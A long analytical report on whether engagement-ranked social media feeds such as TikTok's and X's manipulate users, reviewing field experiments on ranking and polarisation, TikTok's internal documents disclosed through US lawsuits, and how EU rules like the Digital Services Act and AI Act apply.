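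Showing cycling videos to a cyclist matches the content to a taste. Matz and colleagues instead kept the beauty products the same and changed only the advertisements. But introversion isn't a weakness, and someone who prefers a quiet advertisement may still judge the product well. To target a weakness, an influencer would have to identify a person's tendency to make a particular kind of mistake and choose a message that exploits it.

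There is some evidence that software can identify people at risk. *Mining Digital Traces of Facebook Activity for the Prediction of Individual Differences* reports that Facebook activity moderately predicted people's tendency towards problematic use of social networks. In the 2013 study, when given one user and one non-user of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes, Kosinski and colleagues could tell which was which between 65 and 73 per cent of the time.

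Predictions of this quality produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have a gambling problem, and a model correctly classifies two thirds of those with the problem and two thirds of those without it. It will flag about 33 people with the problem and 317 without it. More than nine in ten of its warnings are wrong, so a warning is poor evidence that a particular person is a problem gambler. But problem gamblers make up over 9 per cent of the people flagged, compared with 5 per cent of the whole group, and a casino might pay extra to reach the people flagged.

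Matz and colleagues raise the possibility of showing casino advertisements to people with traits linked to pathological gambling, but neither their campaigns nor the large experiments with language models tested anything like it. An ethical version could use a small, reversible purchase and a countdown timer. Researchers would first estimate from people's records who tends to buy in a hurry, then show the timer to a random half of all participants. If the timer increased purchases mainly among the people they had identified, and those people later returned more of what they bought, the profile would have helped to exploit a weakness. An increase in purchases alone could mean that the timer had reminded people to buy something they wanted.

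A feed may not need a separate profile of this kind. The tests with automated accounts showed that watching and skipping alone can fill a feed with whatever a person lingers on. A feed can also adjust after every video, whereas most experiments on personalisation supply a profile once and measure a single response.

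## Field experiments that change what people see

To find out how a feed's ranking affects people over weeks or months, researchers need to compare different rankings for people who already use a platform. Platforms rarely let outsiders do this, so researchers have paid users to change a setting, used browser extensions to rearrange posts before users see them, or built their own feeds on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds.

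Most of these field experiments concern political posts on Twitter, now X. None changed what TikTok shows people, so they are only indirect evidence about short-video feeds.

### What engagement ranking adds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked timeline with a reverse-chronological one. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked timeline before the users could see them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users about every tweet, including how angry its author was, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

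The table gives the differences between the two timelines in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Ranked timeline compared with newest first | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see similar tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked timeline also contained 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, and its tweets made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents.

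Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but this could have been because people choose to follow angry accounts. Comparing each person's ranked timeline with the newest tweets from the accounts they followed largely rules out that explanation. It doesn't separate the effect of reordering those tweets from the effect of adding tweets from accounts the person didn't follow, which only the ranked timeline contained.

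The bottom row of the table is only limited evidence against engagement ranking. Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked timeline, and Twitter's internal tests had found that they spent more time on the platform with it. The ranking went against people's stated preferences mainly in its choice of political tweets.

Replies may be part of the reason. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared 715 X users' feeds with their stated values. These users mostly followed accounts that shared their values, and they also liked many posts that did. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of their interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But users often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the posts that the For You feed amplified were more like the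 ones they had replied to than the ones they had liked.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely confirmed this explanation. Bier wrote that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content", and that X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times as much weight. Bier said this had cut such content by an order of magnitude, but 404 Media's report gives no supporting data.

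Even so, the study can't show how much of the mismatch came from replies. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* reports that X was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. Democrats would also have had the larger mismatch if X had shown everyone more conservative posts without learning anything from replies. To separate the two explanations, X could stop counting replies for a random half of its users.

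Bluesky let researchers build the ranking themselves. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,000 active users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave less space to toxic posts and very frequent posters, and more to constructive posts.

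According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, moral outrage and political content were about 37 per cent more common in the engagement feed than in the newest-first feed before the election and nearly 80 per cent more common after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a figure of 57.3 per cent for political posts alone after the election.

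One of the journal's referees objected that measuring what each feed contained only checked whether the researchers' software worked. This is a fair criticism of the diversified feed, which showed fewer toxic posts partly because its rules ranked them lower. It is less convincing for the engagement feed, which showed people more outrage even though the researchers designed it to predict engagement, not to look for outrage.

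### Whether people's opinions change

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a reverse-chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three related experiments, which showed users fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources, or no political ads. These changes didn't affect political attitudes either.

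Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that turning off a feed's ranking may not undo the effects it has already had. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American X users to use a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or reverse-chronological, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the reverse-chronological feed, so the researchers could study turning the ranking on as well as off.

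Switching the ranking on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, people whose ranking was switched on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on political views. That part of the experiment had about three times as many people, so the researchers would very probably have detected an opposite effect of the same size.

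The accounts people follow appear to explain part of this difference. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, while posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. Because people still follow these accounts after turning the ranking off, even their reverse-chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

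This resembles the preference shifts in the simulations, since what the system showed people changed whom they chose to follow. But someone who finds and follows a commentator they like has not necessarily been manipulated. People who were already using the reverse-chronological feed had chosen it over the default, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

The result also complicates the Twitter comparison, because if ranking influences whom people follow, it has already influenced their reverse-chronological feeds. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this influence, which may cause their comparison to understate the long-term effect of engagement ranking.

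Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party's supporters and warmth towards one's own. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, found an effect with a more specific change. For a week in the summer of 2024, their browser extension used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. It moved these posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to others', while control groups saw their usual feeds. The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with feeds left unchanged for the first three.

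Moving hostile posts down made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and adding hostile posts made them 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals that start just above zero and end between 4 and 5 degrees. Moving the posts down also made people feel about 5 points less angry while scrolling, and adding them made people feel about 5 points angrier. These changes in emotion had disappeared by the final survey. Since 74 per cent of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience, probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

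The extension moved an average of 85 posts a day down people's feeds in the first case but added only 11 in the second. Adding 11 hostile posts may have as much effect as moving 85 down, perhaps because the added ones all attacked the other side. But the intervals are so wide that the similar results could also be a coincidence.

Stray and colleagues ran a longer experiment with 9,386 people across Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension gave each person either the platforms' own rankings or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives reordered posts to favour qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also ranked insults and moral outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and a fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both parties would value.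 The fifth added news from 95 sources across the political spectrum.

Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. They reduced the researchers' overall index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which is tiny. The evidence for this effect is also fairly weak on its own, because polarisation was one of ten main outcomes. If nothing had changed and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40 per cent chance of at least one passing the usual test of significance. But the estimated effects of all five alternatives were in the same direction, and the result agrees with Piccardi and colleagues' experiment.

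| Experiment | People and length | Change to the feed | Hostility between parties | Other opinions and perceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 for seven weeks | X's ranking on or off | No detectable effect | More conservative views when switched on, no change when switched off |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 for ten days | Hostile posts moved down or added | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party | Less or more anger and sadness while scrolling |
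| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 for six months | Five alternative rankings | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees narrower | No effect on news knowledge or support for violence |
| Brady and colleagues | 2,000 for eight weeks | Three purpose-built feeds | Not a main outcome | Engagement feed made other users seem more hostile to the other party |

The experiments found different effects on attitudes partly because each team changed something different. Switching off a whole ranking algorithm changes many things at once, including how much entertainment and news people see, and some of the effects may cancel out. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, thinks Piccardi and colleagues' experiment helps to reconcile the mixed results of earlier large experiments.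 He thinks changing how much people see of each political side often has little effect, but changing how much animosity they see has a measurable one.

The teams also measured different things. Opinions about a current investigation are probably easier to change than feelings about a party someone has supported for decades. The Bluesky experiment measured beliefs about other people. Users of the engagement feed overestimated how much others disliked the opposing party but underestimated how tolerant others were of toxic posts. Brady suggests these users had seen many people object to such posts.

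None of these experiments could measure the effects of changing a platform's ranking for everyone. People who post would then have different incentives, and friends would share different things, so the effects could be larger than when only a small share of users see the new ranking.

### Other ways to rank a feed

Replacing engagement ranking is one way to test whether it gives people what they want, because if it does, they should use the platform less without it. People used Facebook and Instagram less with a reverse-chronological feed, and turning on X's ranking increased engagement. But rankings designed to show less hostility or more constructive posts had little effect on how much people used the platforms. Stray and colleagues' alternatives reduced active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and increased it by 19 seconds on X. Piccardi and colleagues found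 no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The Bluesky feeds didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared.

These results are good evidence that a platform can show less hostility without losing many users. But Stray's and Piccardi's experiments ran only in desktop browsers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Small changes in time spent also add up for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

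After the election, users of Bluesky's diversified feed reported enjoying the platform more than users of the engagement feed did. But Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings slightly worsened people's reported experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations overall. The decline was largest for the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. Adding news was also one of the two changes that clearly reduced polarisation, so a feed that improves relations between the parties may be less enjoyable.

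A platform could instead rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the 20 or so tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten they most wanted to see. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked one, but most of the reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

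Suppose a left-leaning reader sees 20 tweets, including three that attack the left and three that attack the right. She says she doesn't want the attacks on the left but would like more of the attacks on the right. Ranking by her answers would halve the number of hostile tweets, but the remaining three would all attack people she already disagrees with.

The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by Twitter's ranking, and polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce. Many tweets tied because people could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". As a partial remedy, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, instead of at random. Hostility then fell sharply, and exposure to the reader's own side did not rise.

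Researchers can also ask people about their values rather than about individual posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), two experiments with 141 and 250 people showed that users could set weights on values such as tradition or caring for others and get feeds that reflected them. These feeds differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. According to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, Epstein accepts that such a feed could do little more than echo a person's tastes.

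How a system asks people what they want also matters. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes a system that interviewed people and built a feed from their answers. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the new feed and 29 per cent the baseline. Among people who filled in a structured form instead, 33 per cent preferred the new feed and 28 per cent the baseline, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people may know what they want from a feed but be unable to express it on a form.

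Designers can also rank content for goals other than satisfying anyone's preferences. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports an experiment that was not run on a live platform. One ranking improved the accuracy of people's factual judgements compared with random and engagement-based ranking. Another, designed to bridge divides, brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases.

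### Time people would rather not spend

Many complaints about feeds are about how long people stay on them rather than what they see. In 2020 Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They paid some participants to use social media less for a limited period, and let some set limits on their own future screen time.

People who had been paid kept using social media less after the payments stopped. This suggests that use is partly a habit, in that each day's use makes the next day's more likely. The limits also reduced use substantially, which is evidence of a self-control problem, because someone who always stopped when they wanted to would have no reason to restrict themselves in advance. REDEF's *Economists know how to break your phone addiction* reports a reduction of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, but doesn't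 separate the effects of the limits and the payments.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. REDEF puts this at 48 minutes a day, which implies total use of about two and a half hours. The estimate assumes that the wishes that count are the ones people have when they set a limit on their use. Participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid too little attention to how habits form. This counts against the divided-user model's assumption that people foresee what a visit will be worth.

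The experiment doesn't show how much of this is due to ranking. People also check social media because of messages, notifications or boredom, and some would struggle to put down a reverse-chronological feed. Researchers could find out by offering the same limits to users of ranked and reverse-chronological feeds. If people with ranked feeds set tighter limits or cut their use more, ranking would be adding to the problem.

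Research on regret offers indirect evidence that feeds contribute to it. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reviews a study of 86,402 sessions of app use in which session length did not predict how meaningful or problematic a session felt. Whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit mattered more. Another study found that people rarely regret messaging and posting but often regret scrolling and following recommendations. Most regretted sessions began with a worthwhile purpose and turned into mindless use.

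This is a problem for companies and critics who rely on session length. Someone may regret ten minutes of scrolling but not an hour spent arranging a holiday with friends. But these studies recorded what people did without changing it, so the scrolling may not have caused the regret. People may scroll most when they are tired or unhappy, and they might regret anything else they did in that mood.

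### What a gap between words and behaviour can show

Suppose a man keeps replying to infuriating posts but says he would rather not see them. He doesn't endorse his own engagement, and the tendency to notice insults and wrongdoing is a likely reason for it. The Twitter comparison fits this explanation, because the ranking increased anger more than any other emotion in the political tweets people saw, and people wanted fewer tweets like the ones it chose. The screen-time limits are stronger evidence because people acted on their wish to use social media less, so what they did in the moment conflicted with something they had planned and done, not only with what they said they wanted.

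This kind of gap can also arise without a bias. Someone may reply to a false claim about vaccines because she thinks somebody should, or read reports from a war because she feels she ought to know. She might well tell a survey that she doesn't want more posts like these because they are unpleasant, even though she engaged with them out of considered judgement.

Even if a bias explains the gap, the feed may not be manipulating anyone. An airport bookshop may sell mostly thrillers to travellers who say they mean to read more history, but they had this weakness before they walked in, and the shop may just stock what sells. On most accounts of manipulation, a critic would also need to show how the feed influences people or what its designers intended, though Klenk's account requires only that the feed selects posts without regard to people's reasons.

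Changing the part of the feed that is thought to exploit the bias would give better evidence. If a platform stopped counting angry replies when ranking posts, and people then spent less time on posts they regretted viewing but just as much on posts they valued, the old ranking must have been getting engagement from their lapses.

Stated preferences can mislead as well, and biases can influence them as easily as they influence clicks. People may tell researchers they want serious journalism because it sounds better than celebrity gossip. They can also be wrong about what they will enjoy, and a feed that strictly followed their answers would never introduce them to anything new. Some of what they sincerely want may be bad for others, as with the readers who wanted to keep the attacks on their opponents.

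The timing of the question also affects the answer. *Before You Scroll Again* cites research showing that in the short term people regret what they did more than what they failed to do, and that this reverses in the long run. A survey straight after a session will therefore pick up regret about half an hour of wasted scrolling more readily than regret about missing an important story. A company that ranked posts by such surveys might remove upsetting news that its users would later have been glad to know about.

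## Company documents, regulators' findings and the legal line

Field experiments show how people respond to a ranking, but not what the company behind it knew or wanted. Some of TikTok's internal documents have become public through lawsuits by American states. The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's rules for the largest platforms, has studied others in an investigation. The states and the Commission both argue that TikTok's design harms people. They rely mostly on laws that prohibit unfair business practices or require platforms to manage risks, and these laws don't require proof that a feed manipulates anyone.

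### How TikTok's documents became public

In October 2024, after an investigation of more than two years, 14 attorneys general sued TikTok in separate cases. They had agreed to keep the company's documents confidential, so they blacked out passages that quoted from them. Kentucky's redactions were faulty, and a reporter told Louisville Public Media (2024) that she could read all the hidden text by pasting it into a new document. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024), published by the American broadcaster NPR, described about 30 pages of this material. A judge had already sealed the complaint by then.

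Most of the released material is summaries and short quotations that the state's lawyers picked to support their case. A month earlier, Nebraska's attorney general had similarly released what Legal Newsline's *Internal documents reveal TikTok’s awareness of addictive nature and ineffective safety tools* (2024) called "key excerpts". TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said that Kentucky's complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He pointed to safeguards such as default screen-time limits and parental controls. Some quotations may well look different in context, but TikTok is best placed to show this because it has the full documents.

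### Where the 260 videos come from

The most famous number in the documents is 260, which news reports often present as TikTok's own finding about habits. WKMS (2026), for example, refers to internal research showing that a person forms a lasting habit after watching 260 videos. In the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024), the state's lawyers went further and wrote that "all it takes to hook an average user is viewing 260 videos". Because videos can be as short as 8 seconds, they calculated that watching 260 could take under 35 minutes, and concluded that an average user is likely to become addicted in that time.

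The 35-minute figure for watching 260 videos holds only if every video is 8 seconds long. The bots in Baumann and colleagues' study spent about 50 seconds on each video, and at that pace 260 videos would take more than three and a half hours. The median participant in the data donation study watched about 90 videos a day and would need about three days.

The word "addicted" also comes from Kentucky's lawyers. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, TikTok's own term was the "habit moment", which a new user reaches by watching at least 260 videos in the first week. The figure appeared in presentations about keeping users, and the file Kentucky cites for it also contains a chart of TikTok's U.S. growth.

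This looks like a retention threshold like those many businesses use. A gym might notice that members who come ten times in their first month seldom cancel. The tenth visit may have helped form a habit, but keen people also come more often. Similarly, people who watch 260 videos in a week may already have liked TikTok. To tell which explanation is right, the company would have to get a random group of new users to watch more and see whether more of them stayed. A habit is also not necessarily an addiction, as many people check the weather every morning and have no wish to stop.

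The figure is good evidence that TikTok wanted new users to form a habit and measured its progress, but it is not a reliable measure of how long a feed takes to addict someone.

### What TikTok's own tests found

Other documents are more informative because they report tests. TikTok introduced a prompt that appears by default after 60 minutes of use in a day. According to Allyn and colleagues, teenagers' average use fell 1.4 per cent, from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. The company judged the tool by whether media coverage of it improved public trust, and one project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

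A prompt may have so little effect because the teenagers wanted to keep watching or because it was too easy to dismiss, and the numbers alone don't show which. But the Kentucky Attorney General also cites internal surveys in which users said they spent too much time on the app, and another document states that minors lack the "executive function to control their screen time". Staff who believed this had little reason to expect much from a prompt that leaves the decision to the teenager.

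TikTok's employees also knew how fast a feed could narrow. In a 2020 presentation, a year before the Wall Street Journal published its test with bots, they warned that the app could serve harmful content quickly. One employee who followed several accounts that post sad videos reported falling into a "negative" bubble within 20 minutes. Another document gave the time as 30 minutes of use in one sitting. These times are close to those the Journal and Amnesty International found, although the employee started by following accounts, which gives the app a strong signal.

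A third set of documents concerns livestreams. After Forbes reported in 2022 that minors were performing sexually for paying viewers, TikTok investigated and found that such streams did well on the measures its algorithm uses, so the ranking promoted them. One official concluded that the content with the highest engagement "may not be the content we want on our platform".

The most revealing data may still be unpublished. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), an article on the news site The Record, cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10 per cent of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This doesn't show that the changes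 would have prevented his death. But if TikTok chose the group at random, it could measure the effect of the changes far better than any outside researcher can.

Together, the documents are strong evidence that people at TikTok knew about compulsive use and narrowing feeds while they pursued growth. That knowledge is an important part of the case for manipulation if, as some philosophers think, recklessness is enough. The documents are weaker evidence of what the company as a whole intended, because one employee's remark isn't a policy. The published excerpts also don't show engineers building a system to find each viewer's weaknesses.

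### The American lawsuits

Kentucky accuses TikTok of unfair and deceptive practices under the state's consumer protection law. TikTok asked the court to dismiss the case, partly citing Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from being treated as the publisher of their users' posts. It also cited the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

On 20 February 2026 Judge Kathryn Gabhart of the Scott Circuit Court refused to dismiss the state's case against TikTok (*Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). She reasoned that the state is challenging TikTok's own design and its statements about safety, and that its case doesn't depend on the content of any particular video. Nevada's Supreme Court had taken a similar view of a case against TikTok in November 2025, and courts in several other states had rejected the Section 230 defence in cases against social media companies.

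The order allows the case to continue but doesn't establish that TikTok addicts anyone, because at this stage a judge must assume the state's allegations are true. Gabhart also left open whether the evidence will show that the state's claims interfere with TikTok's editorial choices. That question is harder for ranking than for other features. Infinite scroll works the same way whatever the videos are about, but the complaint that a feed shows an unhappy teenager too many sad videos is partly about the videos themselves. A state could therefore win on autoplay, notifications and misleading safety claims without getting a ruling on engagement ranking.

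TikTok has settled some other cases, including one in the United States just before *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported on the Commission's findings in February. By November, TikTok had also settled with Alabama. Settlements can change a company's behaviour without deciding the disputed facts. Commission officials told The Record that the Alabama settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

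### The Commission's findings against TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to mental health and to minors, and to take effective steps to reduce them. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under this law in February 2024. It issued preliminary findings on addictive design in February 2026, on the protection of minors in July and on the For You feed in November. Preliminary findings set out the Commission's case before the company has answered it, and they are not a final decision.

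The February findings concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), a constant supply of new videos feeds the urge to keep scrolling and can put people into "autopilot mode". The Commission thinks TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It says the screen-time tools are easy to dismiss and the parental controls demand too much time and skill from parents. It proposes changes including phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender system.

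The November findings concern the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* argues that the feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image, and that such "rabbit holes" can damage mental health. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the fuller press release, in which the Commission says the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest", a familiar problem with implicit signals.

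TikTok already tries to space out similar videos, which it calls dispersion, but the Commission considers this ineffective. The Commission also thinks the "Not Interested" button may fail because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over the user's choice. Officials said the button stops working after a while. Their description partly fits Kaplan and colleagues' tests, in which a rejected topic sometimes returned once the account played videos about it again.

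The evidence behind the November findings is hard to judge from outside. Officials told The Record that they had obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, and argued that repetition makes them harmful. But they are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. Outsiders can't tell from the number of videos how many accounts the investigators used, what they compared them with or how they measured harm. The Commission may have a much stronger case than the campaign groups because it has access to company data, but nobody outside the proceedings can check.

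TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate". It can now study the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The amount would depend on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, according to the press release that IT-Online reprinted in February. The legal researcher Cecilia Isola told Stokel-Walker that the process had taken a year or more after earlier findings.

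### Would a feed without viewing time be safer?

The European Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences in the For You feed, stop relying on viewing time, make the feed's controls more accessible and test the algorithm regularly (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

Dropping viewing time as a signal could make a large difference for someone like Ana, who gets weight-loss clips only because of her pauses. It would do less for a teenager who likes every sad video she sees, and giving more weight to likes could narrow her feed faster. She would need a limit on repetition that applies whichever buttons she presses.

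The drawback of ignoring viewing time is that likes are scarce, so the feed would have less information about everyone, including the cyclist who never presses anything and is happy with his cycling videos. The feed might become duller, or people might start to state what they want. TikTok could find out by ignoring viewing time for a random group of users and asking them weeks later how satisfied they were and how much they had seen of subjects they wanted to avoid.

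In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) notes that TikTok accepts in its 2025 risk report that repeated exposure to what it calls "Concentrated Content" can harm people even when each video follows the rules. TikTok rates the risk that remains after its safeguards as medium, but this single rating covers both rabbit holes and other dangers, such as risky challenges. TikTok bases the rating partly on the number of videos it has removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so counting removals can't show whether it works.

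### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has explicitly prohibited certain manipulative AI systems. The European Commission explained in non-binding guidelines published that month that a system breaks the ban only if it meets all the conditions.

| Condition | Does an ordinary feed ranked by engagement meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is an AI system | Yes, if a model that has learned from data produces the recommendations |
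| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Usually not, though "purposefully manipulative" is open to argument |
| Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Difficult to show |
| It thereby causes a decision the person would not otherwise have made | Sometimes, depending on the feed used for comparison |
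| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Not for most users, but possibly for some |

The second condition excludes most feeds. A subliminal technique works below the level of conscious perception, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to notice, whereas people can see the videos in their feed. Ranking a video highly isn't a false statement, even if the video contains one. The remaining category is purposeful manipulation. The guidelines say a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to, so a company isn't exempt simply because no engineer wrote them into the code. But they also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's freedom to decide. On this test, a feed that explains its ranking and has working controls is closer to persuasion than one that hides both.

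A regulator would have to prove every remaining condition and show that each led to the next. Suppose Ana's feed shows her hundreds of weight-loss clips and she develops an eating disorder. Besides evidence that such clips can be harmful, the regulator would need evidence that the way the system selected them impaired her ability to make an informed decision, and that she would otherwise have decided differently.

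A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. It is broader than the first in one respect, because it doesn't require a manipulative technique. Present bias and the pull of outrage don't count as vulnerabilities here, because nearly everyone is subject to them. Loneliness after a break-up probably doesn't count either. A 13-year-old is covered because of their age, and an adult with long-term depression might be covered as a person with a disability. The system must still materially distort the person's behaviour and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

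Feeds for teenagers are therefore the most likely to fall under the Act. One of the guidelines' examples is a game that analyses how each child plays and gives unpredictable rewards to keep the child playing. A video feed is similar in some ways, but the game's designers chose the rewards to encourage excessive play, while a feed may apply the same formula to children and adults. The ban covers effects as well as aims, however, so this difference may not exempt a feed that seriously harms children.

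*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, criticised the draft Act for covering only subliminal techniques and too few kinds of vulnerability. The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and included social and economic situations as vulnerabilities. It didn't adopt the article's proposal to treat measurable psychological traits as vulnerabilities when a system exploits them. It also didn't list lost time as a harm, so an evening of regretted scrolling is unlikely to count as significant harm by itself.

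### Interfaces, explanations and risks

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, it doesn't require significant harm. Article 25's examples include making a service harder to cancel than to join, and repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice they have already made.

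These examples concern how a platform presents choices. Hiding the "Not Interested" button in a menu while the next video starts with a single swipe is fairly similar to them. Ordering videos by predicted watch time is less similar, since ranking mostly selects content. A regulator could argue that the ranking and the interface work together to keep people from stopping, but an ordinary feed doesn't obviously break the rule. The article also excludes practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers.

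Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use, why some matter more than others, and any options for changing them. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer at least one version of the feed that isn't based on profiling. A platform that ranks its feed by engagement can comply with both by stating in its terms of service that watch time matters most and offering a version without profiling that users have to find and switch on. The law doesn't require that version to be the default, so a bias towards defaults may keep most people on the profiled feed.

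Under Articles 34 and 35, which the Commission has used against TikTok, it has to show that the company failed to assess a serious risk properly or to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against it. It doesn't need to prove what any engineer intended, whether users understood the ranking, or whether a particular person watched against their own judgement. A company could break these rules with a feed that everyone understood, if the feed contributed to eating disorders and the company did too little about it. A feed could also manipulate people into watching harmless cooking videos without creating a risk serious enough for these articles to apply.

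This makes the risk duties far easier to apply to ranking than a ban on manipulation is. But a fine under them wouldn't show that TikTok manipulates its users, because the company could be fined just for an inadequate risk assessment.

The next European rules may also avoid the question of manipulation. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told The Record that their TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. According to Isola, the forthcoming Digital Fairness Act may require companies to give consumers effective controls for switching off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. A regulator could check the controls by opening the app and the signals by reading the ranking code, without first deciding whether the feed had manipulated anyone.
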